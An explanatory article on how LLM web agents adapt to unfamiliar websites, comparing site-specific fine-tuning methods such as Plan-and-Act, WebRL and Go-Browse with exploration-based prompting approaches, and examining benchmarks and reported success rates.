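# Adapting LLM web agents to new websites at inference time, compared with site-specific fine-tuning

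## What must a web agent learn about an unfamiliar website?

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a browser. It reads a page, takes an action such as clicking or typing, reads the resulting page, and repeats this until it declares the task finished. Typical tasks include booking a flight, filing a software issue, and retrieving sales figures from an online shop's admin pages.

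An agent that works well on one shopping site may fail on another because a button has a different name or function. Developers have two main ways to adapt an agent to a new site. Site-specific fine-tuning changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) using training data from that site. Inference-time adaptation needs no training set from the site. Instead, the agent explores, stores what it finds, and reads records of earlier attempts in its prompt, usually without changing its weights. Finding out which works better takes experiments, but published results are hard to compare because the agents differ in their base model, the software around it, and how much of a site they had seen before testing.

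### One task in a shop's back office

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) works through a task in the admin panel of an online shop running on Magento, a widely used e-commerce package. The agent must report the number of successful orders in each month of 2022, in the format month:count. It starts on a dashboard with a sidebar (Sales, Catalog, Customers, Reports and so on), where it clicks "Reports", then "Orders". It types 01/01/2022 into the "From" field and 12/31/2022 into "To", picks "Month" from a dropdown menu and clicks "Show Report". Only the first rows of the resulting table fit on the screen, so the agent notes the counts for January to April, scrolls, notes six more months, scrolls again and gives its answer.

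Every web agent runs some version of this loop. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Workflow Memory*, write one turn of it as

$$L(q, M, o_t) \rightarrow a_t, \qquad T(s_t, a_t) \rightarrow s_{t+1}$$

Here $q$ is the instruction, $M$ is any text in the agent's memory, $o_t$ is what the browser shows at step $t$, and $L$ is the language model, which returns an action $a_t$. The website then moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ according to its transition function $T$, and the browser shows a new observation. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action or runs out of steps. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including its instruction, pages and actions. $T$ is in effect the website's own code, which an agent new to the site does not have.

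The harness, the software around the model, prepares pages for the model to read, offers it actions and keeps its history. The raw HTML of a real page is long. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) counted 1,135 elements on an average page. Many agents therefore read the accessibility tree, a condensed version of the page that lists the elements that matter for display. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), each entry in the tree has a number, a role (such as link), its text and its properties. The agent picks a target from this list by its number, so it presses the button "[1582] Add to Cart" by issuing "click [1582]". Other agents use screenshots. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws numbered boxes around the clickable elements of a screenshot and keeps only the three most recent page views in the prompt, along with all earlier thoughts and actions.

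An agent sees only one page at a time, however good its harness is. Deng and colleagues argue that it has to treat a website as partially observable, because the current page shows only part of the site's state and doesn't show what its buttons will do. For example, the Magento dashboard doesn't show how the finished report will look or that reading it will take two scrolls.

*Plan-and-Act* handles this by dividing the work between a planner, a model that breaks the task into high-level steps, and an executor, a model that turns each step into clicks and typing. In the printed example, the fifth step of the first plan was to analyze the report, which was too vague to act on because the planner had written it before any report existed. Erdogan and colleagues therefore have the planner write a new plan after every action. The revised plans specify which rows to read next and include the counts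 found so far, so they also serve as a record of progress. This record isn't always reliable, since the last plan in the example lists 11 orders for November and the final answer gives 5.

### Where information about a site can go

The expression $L(q, M, o_t)$ has two places for what an agent learns about a site: the model $L$ and the memory $M$.

Fine-tuning puts it into $L$. Training continues on recorded trajectories, and each update shifts the weights so that the recorded action becomes more probable given the instruction and the page. If the trajectories come from the website on which the agent will later face its test, the result is a specialist. Full fine-tuning has a practical drawback: every specialist is a new copy of the whole model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix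 $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

where $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is very small. With $d = k = 12{,}288$, the width of GPT-3, and $r = 4$, the two small matrices hold about 98,000 numbers between them, against 151 million in $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original left off.

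With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed per task for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Switching tasks means subtracting one product $BA$ from the model's weights and adding another. They tested LoRA on language tasks, not browsing, but the same savings would let a company keep one adapter per website on top of a single shared model. Someone would still have to produce the training trajectories for each site.

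In-context learning uses $M$ instead. The developer or the agent puts examples or facts in the prompt, and the model uses them with its weights unchanged. The text might be a full trajectory, a rule such as "reports stay empty until you click Show Report", or a workflow, which is a reusable routine extracted from past trajectories. Wang, Mao and colleagues extract routines like searching for a product on Amazon and replace the particular product with a blank, which the agent can fill in for the next task. A person can read such a memory and delete a bad entry, which is hard to do with weights, but the text takes up room in the prompt at every step, and the model may ignore it. A few methods fall between in-context learning and fine-tuning because they make small weight changes while the agent is in use.

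### Wrong names and wrong consequences

*Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch between an agent and a new site. Its example is an agent booking a flight on a travel site it has never visited.

In a syntactic mismatch, the agent gets the site's labels and formats wrong. For example, its earlier training leads it to click "Search" and fill in a field named "destination", but the site's button is named "Go" and its field is named "dest_field". The agent's action fails immediately because the element it targets does not exist.

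In a semantic mismatch, the agent identifies the right element but mispredicts the result of using it. For example, it clicks "Go" expecting a list of flights and plans every later step around that list, but the site opens a pop-up to confirm the date.

The Magento task can involve both syntax and the effects of actions. The syntax includes labels such as "From" and "Period" and the order of month and day in a date. Clicking "Show Report" is an action whose effect matters, because the panel produces the report only after that click.

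The distinction is useful because the two kinds of missing information are found in different places. An agent can find the word "Go" by reading the page closely enough, but the pop-up appears only after a click, so the agent must click or have a record from someone who did. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a separate remedy for each. For syntax, they add a small vector to the model's final layer, adjust it at each step towards the wording of the current context, and reset it for every task. For semantics, they let the agent explore the site before the first task.

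The two kinds of mismatch overlap. If a date field rejects day-first dates and the page gives no hint of this, the agent has a formatting problem that it can discover only by acting. Chen and colleagues trace both mismatches to the same lack of prior knowledge and separate them because they need different remedies. Some errors fit neither category, such as misjudging whether an order that the customer later returned counts as "successful". When Zhou and colleagues asked five computer science students to do tasks in their test environment, half of the failures came from misreading the instruction, giving only part of the answer or stopping halfway. An agent can make those mistakes on a site it knows perfectly, and neither exploration nor site-specific training is an obvious fix.

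### What the agent may have before the first counted task

Suppose the shop owner's request for monthly order counts is the first task that counts toward an agent's score. With no preparation, the agent opens the panel for the first time when the task begins. With free exploration, it has already clicked through the menus, but without any indication of what users would ask. With practice tasks, it has tried similar requests, such as "list the orders for March", and a checker may have marked its attempts. With demonstrations, it has correct trajectories from a person or a script. Exploration logs, practice runs and demonstrations can all go into a prompt or serve as training data for updating the model's weights.

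*One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods more finely, by whether they use ground truth (demonstrations, human feedback or a program that checks the result), whether they need rollouts (runs of the agent) beyond the one attempt that counts, when they learn, and what they keep from task to task.

| Approach | Ground truth | Extra rollouts | When it learns | What it keeps |
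|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Yes | No | Before deployment | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning, self-evolution | Varies | Yes | Before deployment | Weights |
| Exploration memory | Varies | Yes | Before deployment | Memory |
| Retrying a failed task | Varies | Yes | In use | Memory |
| Choosing among several samples | No | Yes | In use | Nothing |
| Training on several samples | No | Yes | In use | Weights |
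| Single-pass memory | No | No | In use | Memory |
| Single-pass weight updates | No | No | In use | Weights |

Their own setting permits only the last two rows, because actions on a real account, such as sending an email or making a purchase, can be irreversible even when the agent is only practicing. This problem doesn't show up in a test environment that resets after each run.

Researchers' labels for their settings are a poor guide to these differences. Chen and colleagues also rule out demonstrations and use the term test-time adaptation, but they allow exploration before the first task. Wang, Gu and colleagues count Chen's method among those that use extra rollouts. The name *Agent Workflow Memory* covers two versions, one that extracts workflows from training examples and one that has only the stream of test tasks.

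Even in the strict setting, an agent that keeps its memory from one scored task to the next gets practice from the test itself, and how much depends on how similar the tasks are. Wang, Gu and colleagues run each of their task lists three times and score every attempt, which is a fair measure of how well an agent learns as it works, but not of how well it performs when it first encounters a site.

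Two published success rates on the admin panel, one from a specialist trained on trajectories from that panel and one from an agent on its first visit, do not isolate the effect of adaptation. If the specialist scores higher, the gap combines the effect of changing weights with the effect of having seen the panel at all, and the newcomer might have closed it by exploring for ten minutes. If the newcomer scores higher, it may just have the stronger base model. The effort each approach takes is also hard to compare, because exploration is worthwhile over many later tasks on the same site but hardly so for one. Isolating adaptation requires holding the model, the harness and the tasks fixed and changing only one thing the agent is allowed. Wang, Gu and colleagues do this by running the adapting agent and a frozen copy of it through the same tasks in the same order.

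### The benchmarks

Mind2Web uses saved snapshots of 137 real websites, with 2,350 tasks that crowdworkers proposed and demonstrated. At each step, the agent receives the snapshot and the correct actions up to that point. A step is correct only if the agent chooses the same element and operation as the demonstration, and a task succeeds only if every step is correct. A different but valid route therefore counts as a failure. Separate test sets cover new tasks on familiar sites, new sites in familiar domains, and new domains.

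WebArena is a simulated environment with working copies of a shop, its admin panel, a forum, the code-sharing platform GitLab and a map, which researchers host on their own machines and can reset. Its 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and programs check the outcome by comparing the agent's answer with a reference or by inspecting the page, the address or the database afterwards. GitLab and the shop software, Magento, are public, so a language model's training data may well include their manuals, and these sites may not be completely "unseen".

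WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 tasks on the same simulated sites, with the same kinds of check. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Agent Bench*, dropped the tasks that span several sites and corrected the answers or scoring rules of nearly forty others. One correction was to the order-count task, where the old reference answer spelled out "January: 11 orders" although the instruction asks for 01:11. They also supply 1,186 training samples from these sites, so an agent trained on them is a specialist on the sites where it is tested. *WebATLAS* (2025) justifies using the smaller set by arguing that many of the original tasks are impossible, since people completed only 78% of them. That inference is weak because many of the human failures were slips. The corrected answers are a better reason for using the smaller set.

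He and colleagues built both an agent and a benchmark called WebVoyager. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, none of which requires a login. People judge whether an agent succeeded from the full record of its screenshots and actions. He and colleagues also used GPT-4V as a judge, and it agreed with people 85.3% of the time. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found much lower agreement when they tried this kind of judge on other agents. They also found that many WebVoyager tasks can be completed with a Google query and one click.

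Xue and colleagues' replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They give the agent a starting address and tell it not to use Google. At least two people label each attempt. An automatic judge, WebJudge, first picks out the task's key requirements and the relevant screenshots, and its verdicts match the human labels about 85% of the time. Tasks on live sites go out of date quickly. Of 650 tasks that Xue and colleagues drew from the original Mind2Web, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution.

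Two results on the same benchmark can come from different test set-ups. *Surfer 2* (2025) ran WebArena with starting prompts written for each category and used a vote among five GPT-4.1 judges as one of its checks. The original set-up includes neither. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Online-Mind2Web under two harnesses with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, which cost $246 in one and $1,577 in the other. Accuracy also differed, though no agent had learned anything about the sites beforehand.

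## How are planners and executors fine-tuned for known websites?

Fine-tuning an agent for a shop's admin panel requires examples of tasks done correctly in that panel. If the agent has a separate planner and executor, the planner learns from requests paired with plans, and the executor learns from pages and plans paired with the right next action. Such data rarely exists, and writing it by hand is slow and expensive, so *Plan-and-Act*, by Erdogan and colleagues, uses language models to produce most of it. They also trained the planner and the executor separately and tested most combinations of the two, so their results help show what site-specific training does.

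### Producing trajectories and plans

The pipeline starts from 1,113 training examples for WebArena-Lite's simulated sites.

The first step is to generate more trajectories. GPT-4o reads five requests from the training set and writes ten similar ones. A language model discards those that look impossible, and a demonstrator agent attempts the rest on the sites. A reward model (a language model that judges whether an attempt succeeded) then keeps only the successes. This added 923 trajectories. Qi, Liu and colleagues had already trained both the demonstrator and the reward model on the same sites for *WebRL* (2024). The pipeline therefore starts with an agent that already specializes in these sites, and Erdogan and colleagues name this need for a capable demonstrator as their main limitation.

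GPT-4o then writes a plan by working backwards from a finished trajectory. It has no access to the sites, so a plan based on the request alone often doesn't match how the site works. GPT-4o groups consecutive actions into steps and lists the actions in each step, which ties the plan to actions that worked. In the order-count task, typing the two dates would become one step, "Set the date range from January 1, 2022, to December 31, 2022".

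A successful trajectory contains about eight actions, so it provides about eight training examples for the executor but only one for the planner. To give the planner more training data, GPT-4o wrote 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans, using existing pairs as examples. It was prompted to infer from those examples what each site allows and not to invent buttons. This took less than an hour because no agent had to carry out the plans, which also means nobody checked whether they work.

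Erdogan and colleagues then ran the planner on a held-out validation set and sorted its failures by website. In the admin panel, it tried to filter the search-terms report by date, although that report has no date filter. It tried to put shirts on sale with "Change status", when the panel requires "Update attributes". On GitLab, it looked for a project's members under settings instead of on the project information page. A language model picked out the training examples most relevant to such failures, and GPT-4o wrote 5,000 variations on those examples.

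Training the planner to replan after every action requires separate examples. The teacher model receives the current page, the earlier plans and the next actions in the successful trajectory. It must write a plan that leads to those actions without mentioning search results that are not yet on the screen, since the planner won't have them during a real task. In one printed example, a search on the map site for "Library at CMU" finds nothing, so the new plan is to search for libraries near CMU.

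Finally, another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, generated reasoning for the plans and actions in the training data. The planner and executor learned to produce similar reasoning before each answer.

### What each addition was worth

Erdogan and colleagues tested these additions on WebArena-Lite with Llama-3.3-70B as both planner and executor. The table shows success rates in percent. From the third row down, each planner adds one thing to the planner in the row above.

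| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on 1,113 examples | Executor also trained on 923 new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.42 | 16.36 | 20.60 |
| Plans from new trajectories | 24.24 | 27.28 | 30.30 |
| 10,000 generated plans | 27.10 | 38.18 | 39.40 |
| 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
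| Replanning after every action | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |
| Reasoning traces | – | – | 57.58 |

The untrained model completes 9.85% of the tasks. A trained planner that replans raises this to 44.24%, even with an untrained executor. Training the executor as well gives 53.94%, and adding reasoning traces gives 57.58%. The gain from the traces is six of the 165 tasks, which could be luck. The traces look more valuable in a smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data with the traces, reached 53.33%, one task fewer than the 70B model without them.

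Adding an untrained planner can make an agent less successful. An executor trained to work alone succeeded on 36.36% of tasks, but one trained to follow plans succeeded on only 17.16% when an untrained planner wrote them. Erdogan and colleagues think the plans did not fit the sites and confused the executor.

The largest single gain for the untrained executor, from 29.63% to 44.24%, came with replanning. The planner got new training data at this step, but it also began reading every page instead of only the first. Its instructions tell it to name the exact link or button where it can, which is part of the executor's job. The table has no row for an untrained planner that replans after every action, so it doesn't show how much of the 44.24% comes from knowing the sites and how much from looking at them more often.

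### Why 1,113 plans were too few

Training the planner on the first 1,113 plans did not improve the trained executor's success rate, which went from 17.16% to 16.36%. Erdogan and colleagues found that the planner had overfitted, meaning it had learned its training plans too closely to produce good ones for new requests. The executor learned much more from the same trajectories because each supplied several pages and actions. A model with 70 billion parameters can come close to memorizing a thousand short plans, and might then answer a request about refunds with the steps for an order report.

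Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the same planner raised the untrained executor's score from 14.21% to 22.42%. Perhaps an executor trained on correct plans follows wrong plans more closely than an untrained one does. Erdogan and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

The 10,000 generated plans raised the trained executor's score from 27.28% to 38.18%, although no agent had visited the sites to produce them. The plans contained little information about the sites beyond what was already in the examples and what GPT-4o knew about public software such as GitLab and Magento. They added variety by using the same menus and forms for thousands of different requests. Without them, the planner apparently had most of the information it needed but too few examples of how to use it.

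Erdogan and colleagues conclude that planning may be more of a bottleneck than execution. The failures they list support this. An agent that knows how to click will still fail to put shirts on sale if its plan sends it to the wrong menu. But the table supports the conclusion only when the agent can replan. With a fixed plan, a fully trained planner and an untrained executor reached 29.63%, less than a trained executor achieved with no planner. So the executor needs site knowledge too, unless the planner keeps reading the pages and revising the plan.

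### Training and testing on the same sites

All the WebArena-Lite results measure site-specific training, because the agent is tested on new tasks from sites it was prepared for. The training trajectories come from these sites, the demonstrator had trained on them, the generated plans stick to their menus, and the last 5,000 plans address failures that Erdogan and colleagues catalogued site by site. The rise from 9.85% to 57.58% therefore estimates how much extensive preparation on five known sites can help one model, with replanning included, and does not measure how well the agent would do on a new site.

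Erdogan and colleagues also report 81.36% on WebVoyager, whose tasks run on live websites, but it is less clear whether that agent is a specialist. WebVoyager has no training set, so they had a GPT-4o agent collect 1,500 trajectories. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote the plans and reasoning, plus another 10,000 plans. They don't name the sites the trajectories came from, but they describe the method as a way to handle a benchmark without training data, which suggests that they used WebVoyager's own 15 sites. In that case, the result is again site-specific. If they used other sites, it would be evidence that the training carries over to new ones, but they don't make that claim.

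The base model also seems to matter more on WebVoyager than on WebArena-Lite. On WebVoyager, a fine-tuned QwQ-32B scored 81.36% and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.08%. On WebArena-Lite, the same two models were less than two points apart. Erdogan and colleagues give no WebVoyager score for QwQ-32B before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 81.36% came from fine-tuning.

### Could prompting have done the same?

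Erdogan and colleagues claim that the weakness of untrained models "cannot be solved with prompting alone". As evidence, they report that Llama-3.3-70B scored 9.85% on its own and 14.21% with an untrained planner. Their claim about prompting was too strong even for the models of the time. On the full WebArena benchmark, their trained Llama-70B agent scored 45.7%, the same as AgentOccam-Judge, which uses GPT-4-Turbo with prompts and no fine-tuning.

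Low scores for untrained models can also come from the harness. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a simple prompt and simplified HTML, and it completed 13.9% of WebArena-Lite. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) reports that GPT-4o completed 37.6% of the full WebArena benchmark with accessibility trees and a different prompt. WebArena-Lite is a corrected subset of the same tasks, so the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain all of the gap.

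The way the training data was made gives another reason to doubt the need for fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote the 10,000 plans by reading a few examples from a site in its prompt and writing plans for new requests there, and those plans were good enough to train a planner on. An obvious comparison would have been a planner that used GPT-4o the same way during the test, giving it a few relevant examples before each task. That planner would have had a harder job, because it couldn't choose its requests as GPT-4o could when generating data. But without that comparison, the experiment shows that training works but not whether it was necessary.

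### Learning from failed tasks

Plan-and-Act's models learn by imitation. WebRL, whose agent produced their demonstrations, uses imitation only for the first stage of training. Llama-3.1-8B completes 4.8% of WebArena-Lite tasks before fine-tuning and 20.6% after learning to imitate the benchmark's demonstrations. The imitating agent often got stuck in loops, such as scrolling down repeatedly when reading a table in the admin panel. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which makes each recorded action more probable without considering whether the whole sequence succeeds.

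They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes its actions more or less probable depending on the outcome. This requires far more tasks than the roughly one thousand in the training set. WebRL generates them in eight phases of 500 tasks each. GPT-4o writes new tasks modeled on ones the agent has failed. A critic, a second model trained alongside the agent, estimates the agent's chance of success on each task, and the system keeps tasks with an estimate between 0.05 and 0.75. This removes tasks that are too easy to teach the agent anything or too hard for it to complete. GPT-4o also screens out tasks that can't be done on the sites.

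Some of the new tasks are clearer versions of old ones. For example, an early task asked for the order quantity from a report on best-selling products in October 2022, "for the year". A later task, about January 2022, specified a yearly interval for the report. Qi and colleagues argue that success on the clearer version helps the agent with the original.

A reward model reads the request, the list of actions and the final page, and answers yes or no. The training then has to work out which actions deserve credit. WebRL scores each one by its advantage, which is roughly how much better things went than the critic expected:

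$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r_T - V(s_t)\big)$$

$V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the chance of success from state $s$. The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last step, when $r_T$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. (The experiments also discount later rewards slightly.) Suppose the critic gives the order-count task a 30% chance of success on the dashboard and 50% once the agent has opened "Reports". If the attempt succeeds, that click has an advantage of 0.45. If the agent later misreads the table and fails, the advantage is −0.05, so training barely penalizes the sensible click.

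The update then minimizes, averaged over actions,

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s, I)} - A\right)^2$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives to action $a$ under instruction $I$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave at the end of the previous phase. The expression reaches zero when the new probability is $e^{A/\beta}$ times the old one. With $\beta = 1$, the click on "Reports" in the successful attempt should become about 1.6 times as likely. A smaller $\beta$ allows much larger changes, and at 0.01 the model overfitted to the newest tasks.

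The agent can also forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. WebRL therefore stores successful trajectories and mixes some of them into each phase, choosing actions that the current model gives a probability between 50% and 95%. When Qi and colleagues removed this store, performance declined as training went on. When they kept the store but generated no new tasks after the first phase, the agent improved more slowly and its performance levelled off lower.

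With the full method, Llama-3.1-8B reached 42.4% on WebArena-Lite and the 70B version reached 49.1%. The gains varied widely by site. On GitLab, the 8B agent's score rose from 6.7% with imitation alone to 46.7% with the full method. It rose from 20.0% to 54.3% in the admin panel, but only from 33.3% to 36.7% on the map. The map score rose at first and then fell, and Qi and colleagues suspect that improving on the shop and its admin panel made the agent worse on the map. A separate LoRA adapter for each site would avoid this, but they did not try one.

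WebRL generates its own tasks, but it still relies on people's work on these particular sites. Its reward model was trained on 12,200 attempts labeled by WebArena-Lite's checking programs. The reward model's judgments matched those of the programs on 80.8% of test attempts, compared with about 72% for GPT-4 given the same input. A company without such programs for its own website would have to write some or use a general-purpose judge that is wrong more often.

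Later projects have mostly kept imitation first and reinforcement learning second. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the second stage to direct practice with a success-or-failure reward, and its results for variants that skip the imitation stage suggest that imitation is important. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* trains an 8B student to imitate Llama-3.3-70B, then applies reinforcement learning. *OpenWebRL* (2026) takes the same approach to the open web, where a small model imitates a few trajectories from a stronger one and then practices on live sites. For planners, *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2026) adds a reward based on how much a plan improves the executor's performance, which tests the plan more directly than comparing it with one written by GPT-4o.

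### Collecting data by graph search

Gandhi and Neubig's Go-Browse needs only a website that an agent can explore, without demonstrations or a list of tasks. It treats the site as a graph whose nodes are web addresses and whose edges are trajectories between them, and it keeps a list of pages it has found but not yet explored.

The system takes a page from this list and has agents explore it. One agent looks for neighboring pages worth visiting and proposes tasks that lead to them. Others propose tasks for the page itself, such as editing a product. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets up to three attempts at each proposed task, and GPT-4o judges the results. The system drops the task if every attempt fails. Otherwise, it keeps the successful trajectory, adds any new page to the list, and has two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-7B, attempt the task several more times.

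Half of these extra attempts start from the page where the task belongs and half from the site's home page. Starting from the task's page is much easier, especially when it is many clicks deep, because the agent doesn't have to find it again. This lets a weak model contribute useful data. Qwen-2.5-7B, the model that Gandhi and Neubig later trained, produced 29.5% of the successful trajectories. Returning to known pages also widens the search. With 30 proposed tasks per site, agents that always began on one page visited 183 different URLs across the five sites, and agents that began on 15 pages visited 260.

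For Go-Browse, Gandhi and Neubig explored 20 pages on each of the five WebArena sites, for just under $1,000 in model fees. They collected 9,504 successful trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on them by imitation, which raised its success rate on the full WebArena from 8.3% to 21.7%. The same model, trained with the same settings on data from NNetNav, reached 18.8%. NNetNav is an earlier method in which agents wander through a site and a language model afterwards infers what task each trajectory could have been. Go-Browse's overall advantage is uncertain (p = 0.094), and on GitLab the NNetNav version was ahead by 19.9% to 15.3%. Go-Browse did best in the admin panel, where useful pages lie deep in the menus, scoring 25.3% against 14.3%.

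Go-Browse's 21.7% and WebRL's 42.4% are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and task sets, and WebRL also had demonstrations, a trained judge and reinforcement learning. Go-Browse shows what imitation can achieve on a site with no existing demonstrations. The model learned mostly about the sites Go-Browse explored, and it completed only 5.33% of tasks on the live websites of Online-Mind2Web.

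Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did much of the exploring, scored 45.4% on WebArena without training on this data, more than twice the score of the small model trained on it. A developer who can afford to run Claude on every task would do better to use it directly than to train the small model. Gandhi and Neubig did not test whether putting Claude's own exploration records in its prompt would improve its score.

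## Can exploring a site beforehand stand in for training on it?

Go-Browse explores a website to produce training data. The same kind of exploration could instead produce notes for the agent's prompt, without any training. Two systems do this. Chen and colleagues have a language model visit the site as invented users and write rules about what its buttons do. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) has a program click through the site in a fixed order and store a map of its pages and menus. Both report that exploring helps, but the gain from knowing the site is modest in both cases.

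### Inventing users to find out what buttons do

Chen and colleagues call their method dynamics grounding, where "dynamics" means how a site changes in response to actions. First, GPT-4o generates ten new personas from the website's name and a few sample personas. Each has a name and a sentence or two about what that person does on the site. On the travel site from their flight-booking example, one might be a first-time user who wants to see what happens if she searches without choosing a date. They chose personas over telling the explorer to find as many new pages as possible because they expected a user with a purpose to carry out longer sequences of actions, and so to encounter behavior that aimless clicking would miss.

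GPT-4.1 then explores the site as each persona, for up to 30 steps. After every action, a model compares the page before and after, and writes a rule that records the starting state, the action and the change. For example, a rule might be that clicking "Go" on the main page opens a calendar. The explorer's prompt includes the growing list of rules and an instruction to try something that isn't on the list yet.

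Most of these rules are useless. The explorer produced 334 for each WebArena site, and Chen and colleagues had o3, a reasoning model, remove the repetitive and trivial ones. For example, o3 removed an admin panel rule that clicking "Country of Manufacture" opens a list of countries. They told it to keep surprises, including buttons that did nothing when they should have. This left 53 rules for GitLab, 52 for the shop, 50 for the admin panel, 23 for the forum (a copy of Reddit) and 18 for the map.

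The remaining rules go into the agent's prompt for every task on that site. Exploration happens before the first task, as in WebATLAS, so the agent gets the same rules whether it has to count orders or change a price.

### The average gain is smaller than reported

Chen and colleagues report that the rules raised GPT-4.1's average success rate on WebArena from 30% to 35%. They also report the results and number of tasks for each site, so the average can be checked. The last column below is the change in success rate multiplied by the number of tasks.

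| Part of WebArena | Tasks | GPT-4.1 alone | With rules | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 48% | 45% | −5.4 |
| Admin panel | 182 | 31% | 27% | −7.3 |
| Shop | 187 | 37% | 33% | −7.5 |
| Reddit | 106 | 29% | 42% | +13.8 |
| Map | 109 | 28% | 31% | +3.3 |
| Several sites at once | 48 | 2% | 23% | +10.1 |

Without the rules, the average over all 812 tasks is

$$\frac{180(0.48) + 182(0.31) + 187(0.37) + 106(0.29) + 109(0.28) + 48(0.02)}{812} = \frac{274.2}{812} \approx 33.8\%$$

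With the rules, the same sum is

$$\frac{180(0.45) + 182(0.27) + 187(0.33) + 106(0.42) + 109(0.31) + 48(0.23)}{812} = \frac{281.2}{812} \approx 34.6\%$$

With the rules, GPT-4.1 completed about seven more of the 812 tasks, a gain of 0.9 percentage points rather than 5. Rounding in the site figures can't explain the difference, since it could shift each total by about four tasks at most. Weighting every row equally doesn't reproduce the reported averages either, as it yields 29.2% and 33.5%.

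The most striking result, which Chen and colleagues feature in their abstract, is that GPT-4.1's success rate on tasks that span several sites rose from 2% without the rules to 23% with them, or from one task to eleven. But the 2% looks oddly low, because GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model, completed 12% of these tasks with or without the rules. Something specific may have gone wrong in GPT-4.1's run without rules, in which case the increase is weak evidence of how useful the rules are for hard tasks in general.

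### Which agents did the rules help?

GPT-4.1 did worse with the rules on the three sites that have the most tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that on an ordinary site the rules mostly state the obvious, and that the longer prompt then hurts performance. The lengths of the lists fit this explanation, since those three sites had 50 or more rules each, while the two sites where GPT-4.1 improved had 18 and 23.

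Prompt length can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-4o mini received the same rules and improved on every site. It went from 9% to 18% on GitLab and from 18% to 26% on the shopping site. Its reported average, which rose from 12% to 18%, does agree with the task counts. A likely reason is that GPT-4.1 already knew much of what the rules covered about GitLab and online shops, and GPT-4o mini did not.

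In the recount, GPT-4o mini gained six points from the rules and Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, gained three, while GPT-4.1 gained less than one. These results suggest the opposite of Chen and colleagues' claim that models that follow instructions better, such as GPT-4.1, gain the most.

Weak models can also do the exploring. When GPT-4o mini explored the sites and wrote the rules itself, it reached 19%, compared with 18% using GPT-4.1's rules. Qwen2.5-14B reached 20% with either its own rules or GPT-4.1's. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent can improve itself, but they apparently still used o3 to filter the rules, so a stronger model decided which ones the agent saw.

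Chen and colleagues compare their written rules with one trained system, an earlier one by Chae and colleagues. It collects transitions from a site and trains a separate 8-billion-parameter model on them to predict the result of each action the agent is considering. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, that system scored 13.5% on WebArena, less than the written rules. However, Chen and colleagues give only its average score, and the system trains a model to predict pages rather than an agent to complete tasks. The agents that Erdogan and colleagues fine-tuned on these sites gained far more than six points.

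### A map made by clicking everything

WebChallenger's explorer starts on the homepage and clicks each clickable element in order. It has no personas and doesn't use a language model to decide where to go. If a click leads to a new page, the explorer adds that page to a list to visit later. If the address stays the same but new elements appear, it records them as the contents of a menu and clicks them too. After each click, it reloads the original page.

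Real sites have far too many pages for this to work without shortcuts. In a list of products, the explorer clicks through only one item, on the assumption that the others behave the same way. It also compares the layout of each new page with those it has stored. If a second product page has the same sections as the first, the explorer saves it but doesn't click its buttons. On WebArena, it goes at most two levels below the homepage and stops after 500 pages or twelve hours.

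A program uses the HTML structure of each page to divide it into sections, such as a navigation bar, a form or a table. A language model then writes a one-sentence summary of each section and of the whole page, which is its only role in the exploration. The resulting map contains these summaries, the page addresses and the contents of the menus.

The agent reads very little of this map at a time. At the start of a task, it picks a few bookmarks from the list of known pages and can jump to them at any point. While it works, it can also see what is inside a menu before opening it. Before each new task, Hwang and colleagues reset the memory to its state right after exploration, so the agent can't use what it learned in earlier test tasks.

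### What each kind of explorer misses

The crawler is thorough, but it can only discover what clicking reveals. It would find the order report in the admin panel and save its address. It never types a date, so it couldn't discover which date format the form accepts. It also skips buttons that submit, save or delete, which keeps it from altering the site but means it can't learn what those buttons do.

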